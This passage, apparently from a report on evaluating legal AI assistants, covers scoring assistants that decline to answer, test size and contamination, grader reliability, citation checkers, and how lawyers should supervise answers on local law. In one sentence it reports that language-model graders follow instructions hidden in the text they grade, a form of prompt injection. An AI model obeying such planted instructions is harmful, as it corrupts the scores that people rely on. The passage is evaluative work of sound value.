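A lawyer in one of the ten states would get a wrong answer every time from the first assistant and one time in five from the second. Averaging the two groups shows the difference, but a lawyer in Alabama needs the result for minority rules, or for Alabama itself. So the tester should report results separately for each type of item, and for each state with enough items.

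### Scoring an assistant that declines

Averages are also unfair to an assistant that declines at the right times. Suppose two assistants take a test of 200 items, each of which has a definite answer and includes all the text needed to reach it. Assistant A answers every item and gets 30 wrong. Assistant B declines 80 items and gets 8 of the other 120 wrong. On the 80 items B declined, A got 22 wrong and 58 right.

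By plain accuracy, A scores 85% and B only 56%, because B gets no credit for declining. The cost formula from the previous section instead counts each wrong answer as *k* unnecessary reviews. If the 58 items that A answered correctly are B's unnecessary reviews, the costs are

$$\text{A} = 30k, \qquad \text{B} = 8k + 58.$$

B is better when 30*k* is more than 8*k* + 58, which is when *k* is above about 2.6. Having a person look up all 200 answers would avoid every error, but 170 of the reviews would be unnecessary because A had those items right.

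| *k* | Assistant A | Assistant B | Look everything up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 66 | 170 |
| 3 | 90 | 82 | 170 |
| 5 | 150 | 98 | 170 |
| 10 | 300 | 138 | 170 |
| 20 | 600 | 218 | 170 |

A is best when *k* is below 2.6, B is best from 2.6 to 14, and looking everything up is best above 14. The formula leaves out the 22 reviews that would have caught an error. An office with few reviewers might count all 80 reviews, which would raise the point where B overtakes A to about 3.6.

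### Who should set the cost ratio

Demir argues that the lawyer or firm using the tool should make this decision, rather than the vendor, because the stakes are so different for a person drafting a first motion without a lawyer and a firm filing an appeal. A vendor could also pick a value at which its own product scores best.

An office can get a rough value for *k* by dividing the cost of a wrong answer by the cost of a review. Suppose a review takes a lawyer 15 minutes at $300 an hour, or $75. A New York landlord has $1,500 of real damage to deduct, and would lose that right by relying on a wrong deadline. The wrong answer costs as much as 20 reviews, so *k* is 20 and the lawyer should look up the law. If the assistant is only suggesting issues to research, a wrong suggestion might cost no more than one review, and A would be the better tool. The same office therefore needs different values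 of *k* for different tasks.

A firm has a conflict of interest too, because it pays for the reviews while the client may bear most of the loss from a wrong answer. It should base *k* on the client's loss and write the value down before seeing the results. For their risk weights, Taranukhin and Shwartz likewise want test designers and legally trained reviewers to fix the values in advance, and then to show how the results would change under other values.

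An organization that offers a legal aid chatbot to the public has to set *k*, because users can't. It should assume that many of them will act on an answer without checking it.

### How many items are enough

A perfect score on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. If an assistant's true error rate is *p*, its chance of getting *n* independent items right in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of 5%, the chance of getting through 60 items without a mistake is

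$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046.$$

If an assistant makes no errors on 60 items, we can rule out an error rate above about 5% with 95% confidence, but not a lower rate. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items, so ruling out an error rate above 1% takes about 300 items without an error.

The same limit applies to each type of item. If only 6 of the 60 items concern minority rules, an assistant that gets all six right could still have an error rate of 39% on such rules. A test of 200 items spread evenly over the seven types would have about 28 of each, and an assistant with a perfect score on one type could still have an error rate of about 10% on that type.

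The items must also be independent, meaning that a mistake on one does not make a mistake on another more likely. Running six items ten times does not produce 60 independent items. Asking the deposit question in 50 states does not produce 50 independent items either, because one habit, such as always answering "30 days", could cause many of the errors. Covering all 50 states does show how the assistant did on that question in every state, so no state's result has to be estimated from the others, but its performance on other legal questions remains uncertain.

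The comparison of A and B is uncertain too. A got 22 of the 80 declined items wrong, or 27.5%, but with so few items the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 38%. The value of *k* at which B becomes better could therefore lie between about 1.6 and 4.3. A firm that estimates *k* at 3 can't tell from this test which assistant to choose, but one that estimates it at 10 can be fairly sure B is better.

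### How the test itself can fail

A model may have seen the items and their answers during training. If it memorized the answers, its score would be meaningless, though it is fine for it to have read the statute. Demir checked for a related problem with court decisions. When given only a case's citation, without the passage that cited it, the strongest models picked the right holding about three times in four, compared with one in five for guessing. When he gave the models the passage but disguised the names and citations, their accuracy fell by only 0.5 to 5.7 points, so they mostly did not depend on recognizing the case. He could not rule out that they had seen the passages during training.

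A tester can reduce this risk by keeping the items private and changing the facts for each round. A few items could state an invented rule, as in *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, but these test only whether a model can apply a rule, not whether it knows or can find one. Running the test on a vendor's system also exposes the questions to the vendor, so the contract should forbid training on them.

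Answer keys go out of date. San Francisco's interest rate changes every March, so an item about the current rate is valid for a year at most. Testers should recheck every official text just before each round of testing, or the test will penalize an assistant for giving a correct answer that is newer than the key.

Vague questions cause scoring errors that aren't the assistant's fault. "How long does a Florida landlord have?" has two correct answers, depending on whether the landlord claims any of the deposit. Afane and colleagues had the same problem with programs that let unemployed people start a business while collecting benefits. STARA's output included five states that were missing from the Labor Department's list. Maryland and Vermont had active programs, California and Washington had laws that allowed one but no active program, and Minnesota had an equivalent program under another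 name. The researchers accepted all five, but a grader who read "has a program" strictly might have rejected three. Before the test, two lawyers should answer each item from its wording alone, and the builder should rewrite any item they answer differently.

Automated graders also make mistakes. A program that searches for "60 days" would pass a response to the Birmingham tenant that listed every deadline from 14 to 60 days. Language models can read the whole response, but *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) reviews evidence that these models grade differently from one run to the next, favor long answers and follow instructions hidden in the text they are grading.

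Human graders are an imperfect standard too. In one German study that Nagl describes, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 practice exams on an 18-point scale, and the highest and lowest marks for the same exam were 6.47 points apart on average. Nagl concludes that a rubric written for the specific task does the most to make automated graders agree with human ones. For the Birmingham item, the rubric could require an answer to give the 60-day deadline, cite the right section, and present no other deadline as Alabama's.

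The rubric should also define in advance what counts as declining to answer. Under Kirichenko and colleagues' broad definition, "Usually 30 days, but check your state's law" could count as an abstention because of the caveat. For the Birmingham tenant, that answer should fail because the tenant may remember only the 30 days.

A person should also check a random sample of the automated grades. Liao sorted responses by searching for phrases such as "I am not sure", and had to exclude Chinese legal terms that contain the same characters. Two people then checked 50 responses, with an agreement score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Comparing automated graders is a weaker check. Franzone and colleagues found that other models' grades preserved 91.7% of the preferences based on their main grader. But models that have all learned the majority rule could agree on a wrong grade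 for Alabama, so graders should work from the recorded text of the law.

The final audit must treat every assistant alike, unlike the recheck of the LaborBench answers, which concentrated on STARA. The tester should remove the assistants' names, recheck every answer that disagrees with the key, and rescore every assistant with the corrected key. The tester should also check a sample of the answers that match the key, since an assistant and the person who wrote the key can miss the same exception.

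Even a sound test covers only the places and subjects in it. In the test by Curran and colleagues, the models misdescribed the law they cited in 41% of responses about employment in Sydney and 43% in Los Angeles. For housing, the figures were 79% in Sydney and 55% in Los Angeles. A tester who asked only about employment would have concluded that the models knew the two cities' laws about equally well. The models date from 2024, but the same mistake is possible with any model. A good result on Texas deposits is therefore little reason to trust an assistant on Texas overtime pay or Vermont deposits. After a model update, the tester should also rerun the Texas items.

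## How to supervise an assistant on a question of local law

A test can show how often an assistant goes wrong on one kind of question, but a lawyer has to find out whether a particular answer is right before advising a client. Suppose a tenant who has moved from San Francisco to Dallas asks a Dallas lawyer whether the former landlord missed the deadline for returning a $3,000 deposit. The tenant rented the San Francisco apartment for three years and left on November 2, 2026. On November 27 the landlord mailed back $1,200 and a list of $1,800 in deductions.

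November 27 was day 25, so the landlord would have met Texas's 30-day limit but missed California's 21-day limit by four days. An assistant that assumes the law of the lawyer's own state applies will therefore give the wrong answer.

### From intake to signature

| Step | What the assistant should do | What remains for the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the place, court and date | Ask where the home was, when the tenant left and where a case would go | Confirm the facts from the lease and decide whose law governs |
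| 2. Get the controlling text | Quote it, with its section number and effective date | Reject any answer that comes without it |
| 3. Read it in an official source | Link to the official page | Read the whole section, including exceptions and any dates inside it |
| 4. Check the other layers | Search for amendments, regulations, court decisions, city ordinances and court rules, and list what it could not search | Search whatever is on that list |
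| 5. Look for omissions | Search again from the question, ignoring its first draft | Consider what else a local lawyer would raise |
| 6. Record the check | Keep a log of its searches and sources | Note what they read, when, and what they concluded |
| 7. Decide on local counsel | List the points it could not settle | Make the decision, then sign |

The apartment's location matters here, not the client's new address. The court matters too, because a claim of this size would normally go to small claims court in San Francisco, where lawyers ordinarily can't appear for a client. So the Dallas lawyer will sign a letter to the landlord, and the client would file any claim alone. If the assistant gives a deadline before it has the place and date, the lawyer should supply them and start again.

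The assistant should then quote section 1950.5(h)(1) of California's Civil Code, because a summary with a citation can mislead. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender gives the example of asking the AI tools in Westlaw and Lexis whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity. A tool might reply that the courts are split and cite a case that turns out not to support this. The lawyer should also read the rest of section 1950.5, because another subsection lets a court award up to twice the deposit, on top of the actual loss, if the landlord kept the money in bad faith.

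The other layers change the advice further. If the client paid rent electronically, the 2025 amendment affects how the landlord had to return the money. San Francisco's ordinance adds interest of $126 a year at the current rate, so the lawyer has to ask whether the landlord has been paying it. Under the California Supreme Court's decision in *Granberry v. Islay Investments* (1995), a landlord who misses the deadline must return the whole deposit but can still claim for unpaid rent, repairs and cleaning in court if it acted in good faith. The client can therefore demand the other $1,800, but should know that the landlord may still try to prove the damage. An assistant that had read only the statute might have told the client that the landlord had lost any claim to the money.

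Omissions are the hardest errors to find, because comparing a draft with its sources doesn't reveal them. Williams (2026) argues in *From Process to Evidence*, an analysis of New York's rules on legal AI, that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. A New York judge quoted there describes one kind of omission as "jurisdictional slippage", in which AI-assisted filings ignore controlling decisions of the state's own appeals court.

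For local law, though, the lawyer need not redo everything. A rule about San Francisco deposits can come only from the state code, state regulations, appellate decisions, the city's code or the court's rules, and the lawyer can check these in order without looking at the draft. This is still research, but it takes much less time than starting with no idea of what the law might be.

The record can be short. For this client, it might read, "Civil Code § 1950.5, Legislature's site, read December 5, 2026. S.F. Administrative Code ch. 49 and Rent Board rate, same day. *Granberry*, read in full, still good law. Court rules not checked, no filing planned." Unlike a general policy, a form like this makes a skipped step visible. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams describes, a firm's written policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently, but a lawyer still filed fabricated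 material. Over time, the records also show how often the assistant was right on each kind of question.

### When to bring in a local lawyer

In the San Francisco case, the texts are fairly clear, the sum is small and the client can use small claims court, so hiring a California lawyer might cost more than it saves. The Dallas lawyer must still find out whether writing to a San Francisco landlord about California law counts as practicing law there, which is also a question of California law.

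A local lawyer is necessary when the court requires one, and worth consulting when the search found no controlling text, when authorities conflict, or when the answer depends on unwritten habits, such as how a clerk's office treats a late filing. Someone who handles San Francisco tenancies every week will probably think of the interest ordinance without looking for it.

The local lawyer should get the facts, the texts already found and the list of unsearched sources, and should get them early. In the Delaware federal case described above, local counsel said he received the brief at the last minute. A good assistant can make the consultation cheaper by narrowing it. A local lawyer can answer "Does any city rule besides chapter 49 affect this deposit?" in a few minutes, but could spend hours on "Please review the attached."

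### Which behaviors reduce the checking

Under Opinion 512, the appropriate amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, so a lawyer can reasonably do less when an assistant makes its errors easier to see. The assistant probably saves the most time by quoting the law and linking to it, because the lawyer then has to read the law but not find it. If it also lists the sources it did not search, the lawyer has a better idea of where to look for omissions. Asking which jurisdiction the question concerns removes one common cause of error. When the assistant declines to answer instead of guessing, the lawyer does not have to check a guess.

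Other behaviors, such as the general reminders in *Cork v Smith*, save the supervisor no work. An assistant's stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether it is right. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) gave three chatbots 60 problems in Indian contract law. ChatGPT gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of at least 9 out of 10 on 4 problems, Perplexity on 9 and Meta AI on 19. The prompt told the chatbots to answer as a senior judge and give a definite verdict, which may have inflated their confidence.

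Lawyers have a duty to verify an assistant's answer independently, so they still need to read the sources themselves, even when the assistant quotes them and lists what it didn't search. The quotations may be wrong, and the list may be incomplete. A model rule that New York judges have been able to adopt since June 2026 likewise requires people to "carefully review" AI-assisted filings and "independently ensure" that they contain no fabricated material. Agreement from a second AI model is only weak confirmation, since both models may have learned the same majority rule.

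### What citation checkers can and can't find

Software can do some of the citation checking. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Patty Liu, Dominik Stammbach and Peter Henderson of Princeton University first measured how much there is to check by giving eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 drafting tasks, which they had reconstructed from real filings that contained fabricated citations. They looked up more than 8,000 case citations in Westlaw and CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case didn't exist or if the name and reference belonged to different cases.

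The fabrication rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one fabrication at GPT-4o's rate and 74% at GPT-5.1's. Newer models also cited more cases per document than the oldest ones, and less famous cases, which take longer to verify. GPT-5.1 is now a year old, so these figures don't show how often current models fabricate, but they do show that a newer model doesn't always fabricate less.

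The researchers then tested whether AI agents could catch bad citations. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed before 2022 and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 descriptions of court decisions that older models had written, most of them wrong. The agents could search CourtListener and the web. The table shows the share of errors that two of them found in the 390 excerpts set aside for testing:

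| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | 100% | 94% |
| Name and reference from different cases | 100% | 84% |
| Altered quotation | 95% | 72% |
| Misstated holding | 83% | 66% |
| Wrong page reference | 53% | 4% |
| All errors | 84% | 63% |
| *Share of warnings that were correct* | *41%* | *76%* |

These results replace those in the May 2026 version of *Who Checks the Citations?*, in which GPT-5 scored 82.8% overall and 18.2% on wrong page references. Claude Code, the newer system, found fewer errors than GPT-5 but gave far fewer false warnings. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 missed 16 and gave about 120 false warnings, while Claude Code missed 37 and gave about 20. A larger share of the warnings would be false in a careful lawyer's brief, because it would contain fewer errors.

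Some of the failures come from the data available to the agents. About a fifth of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, so they often couldn't confirm a page reference. CourtListener lacked 132 genuine citations in the test. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of these and Claude Code 11%, while a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, flagged 66%. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a case is still good law. A newer model with the same database would still have to work around these gaps.

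A checker like this would help with *Granberry* but do little for the rest of the San Francisco letter. The test covered only case citations, and most of the answer comes from a statute and an ordinance. Even if the checker covered statutes, it wouldn't reveal that a letter had left out interest, because a letter that never mentions chapter 49 has no citation to it to check. A letter that wrongly relied on Texas's 30-day section would also pass.

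To find an omission, software has to start from the question and research what San Francisco law requires of a landlord who holds a deposit. This research has all the weaknesses of retrieval described earlier.

### How well people catch an assistant's errors

The most relevant trial of human review comes from Los Angeles, where the county court handles up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases. In these judgments, the court rules for the creditor because the debtor never responded, so no opponent points out mistakes. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check such requests against seven requirements, most of them from California's Civil Code. Half the students also saw an AI recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the case file.

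| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | about 88% | about 94% |
| Time per requirement | about 49 seconds | about 37 seconds |

The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without AI got right. The assistant helped more with some requirements than with others. Students with AI caught 94% of the requests that went beyond the original complaint, compared with 61% for students without it. But they caught only half of the six cases with a defect in the debt's chain of ownership, the same as students without AI.

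The design of the assistant probably helped. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which people were more likely to accept wrong advice when given free-form explanations, and less likely when given evidence they could check. This supports asking a legal assistant for the text of the law rather than a persuasive account of it.

The trial doesn't show how well lawyers would find a missing local rule. Legal experts had already identified the requirements and put them in a checklist, and all the evidence was in a file of about 55 pages. In the deposit example, the lawyer would similarly have a form with a box for San Francisco's interest. The students were also new to the work, though they had up to 10 minutes per case, compared with about four for court staff.

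People also differ in how carefully they check. John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they verified AI citations. Those who had met several fabricated citations rated themselves 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had met none. The researchers' interpretation is that students learn from bad experiences, but it could also be that students who check more find more fabrications. Under either explanation, a lawyer who has never caught an assistant in an error may not have looked, which is a good reason to make the check a fixed routine.

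### Whether checking cancels the time saved

Yuvaraj argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) that as AI makes legal work faster, the effort needed to verify it rises to match, so the net value to a lawyer is often negligible. He presents this as a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply from a practitioner's point of view, objects that the argument rests on no robust new evidence and that lawyers can use AI for some parts of a file without using it for research.

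The Los Angeles trial is evidence against the general claim, because students who could check the AI's quotations finished faster and made fewer errors. Another trial, *AI-Powered Lawyering*, gave upper-level law students six legal tasks with a retrieval tool, a reasoning model or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and AI World (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% on five of the tasks. The retrieval tool led to about as many fabrications as working without AI, but the reasoning model, OpenAI's now outdated o1-preview, introduced more. The productivity gains don't show that the students checked as thoroughly as a lawyer must. One of the researchers wrote in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* that in many contexts, correcting AI-assisted work had been slower than doing it directly, especially for highly skilled lawyers.

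The time an assistant saves should depend on whether checking its answer is easier than finding the answer. Comparing a quotation with section 1950.5 takes a minute or two, while finding the section in an unfamiliar code can take much longer. Checking whether the assistant missed a local rule takes about as long as looking for the rule, because the lawyer has to search the city's code whatever the assistant reports. An assistant will therefore save less time on a single question of local law than on drafting the letter that follows.

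Williams says that when checking is too burdensome, a lawyer can decline the work, do it without the tool, use the tool only for the parts the lawyer can check, check everything anyway, or check some of it and accept the remaining risk. Using the tool only for checkable parts suits most local questions. The assistant finds candidate texts and drafts the letter, and the lawyer decides what the law is.

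### When a tested tool could justify skipping the check

A lawyer who checks an assistant's answer has the benefit of both the tool's research and their own. The best argument for relying on a tested tool without checking it is that human research is fallible too. *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (Legal Cheek, 2025) reports that AI tools scored 80% for accuracy in the VLAIR comparison and lawyers working without AI scored 71%, although the lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. In Los Angeles, Worledge and colleagues audited 188 default judgments and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should not have granted them. But these figures compare a lawyer alone with a tool alone, not with a lawyer who checks the tool's answer.

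Whether a check is worth its cost depends on the error rate. Suppose it takes 15 minutes at $300 an hour, catches 80% of errors, and protects a client who would otherwise lose $1,800. It pays for itself when the assistant's error rate *p* satisfies

$$p \times 0.8 \times 1{,}800 > 75, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 5.2\%.$$

To skip the check on cost grounds, the lawyer would need evidence that the error rate is lower than this. By the calculation in the previous section, the assistant would have to answer about 58 questions of the same kind without an error. If a mistake would cost the client $80,000 and the check took an hour, it would have to answer about 640.

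A San Francisco tenants' clinic could test an assistant on 58 deposit questions, but the Dallas lawyer couldn't, because he or she may see only one such case in a career. Good results on Texas deposits wouldn't be a substitute for that test. Williams adds that a model's performance can change even when its name stays the same. Some courts also require the check regardless of the time or expense, as California will for citations in filings from January.

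A lawyer should read the controlling authority every time a client will act on the answer. Testing is still useful for choosing an assistant and deciding which parts of its work need the most attention.

### People without a lawyer

Many people who ask an assistant about a deposit will have nobody to check the answer. Self-representation rose to 16.8% of non-prisoner federal civil cases after nearly two decades between 9.5% and 12.1%. Zhang and colleagues estimated a rise of 6.6 percentage points relative to prisoners' cases in the same 89 districts, or 5.7 after allowing for an earlier upward trend. The timing suggests that AI contributed but doesn't prove it. Deposit disputes mostly go to state courts, where about three-quarters of civil cases involve at least one person without a lawyer, according to figures that Lou and Shin cite.

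Few of these users seem to verify what they read. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 153 accounts, posted on Reddit, of people using AI for real legal problems, along with 5,341 reactions from other users. A minority compared several models or asked a Reddit community to review the advice, but far more didn't mention any checking. Some may have checked without saying so, and Reddit users may not be typical. Asking a Reddit community is more likely than comparing models to reach somebody who knows the local rule.

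An assistant for the public should therefore do more than one for lawyers:

- It should ask for the address of the home and the relevant dates before giving any deadline, because many users won't know that these matter.
- It should repeat the facts it relied on, so that the user can correct them or add one that is missing.
- It should turn a period into a calendar date, such as "November 23", and link to the official text or to a court's own guide.
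- It should name what it did not check, in words the user can act on: "I did not look for San Francisco rules. The city's Rent Board can tell you about them."
- It should give the user a specific place to get free help, such as the court's self-help center or a local legal aid office. The referral test described earlier found current models weak at this.

When the assistant can't confirm a deadline, the safest assumption depends on who has to act. A landlord who may have 14 or 30 days to return a deposit should return it within 14, and a person who may have 30 or 60 days to appeal should file within 30. But a tenant waiting for a landlord to pay should wait out the longest period that might apply before suing, as long as the tenant's own deadline to sue isn't close. An assistant that always gave the shortest period would lead an Alabama tenant to sue too early.

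Refusing to discuss law at all would protect the assistant's maker more than the user. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, argues in Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026) that setting the standard for these tools so high that nobody uses them would do a disservice to people without lawyers. Judge Pamela Gates of Arizona is more doubtful, and says AI gives people more access but perhaps not more justice. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal AI, recommends that courts provide professional tools.

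The cost of checking a source also affects whether an assistant should rely on it. Canada has a free national database of court decisions, and a tribunal there expected a person without a lawyer to check citations with "a simple search". *Who Checks the Citations?* notes that in the United States a commercial search can cost up to $100 and free databases have gaps. The tenant from San Francisco can read section 1950.5 and the Rent Board's interest rates for free but may have no easy way to find out whether a later decision has changed *Granberry*. For such a user, an assistant should rely on statutes and official guides where it can, and refer the user to legal aid on any point that depends on a court decision.
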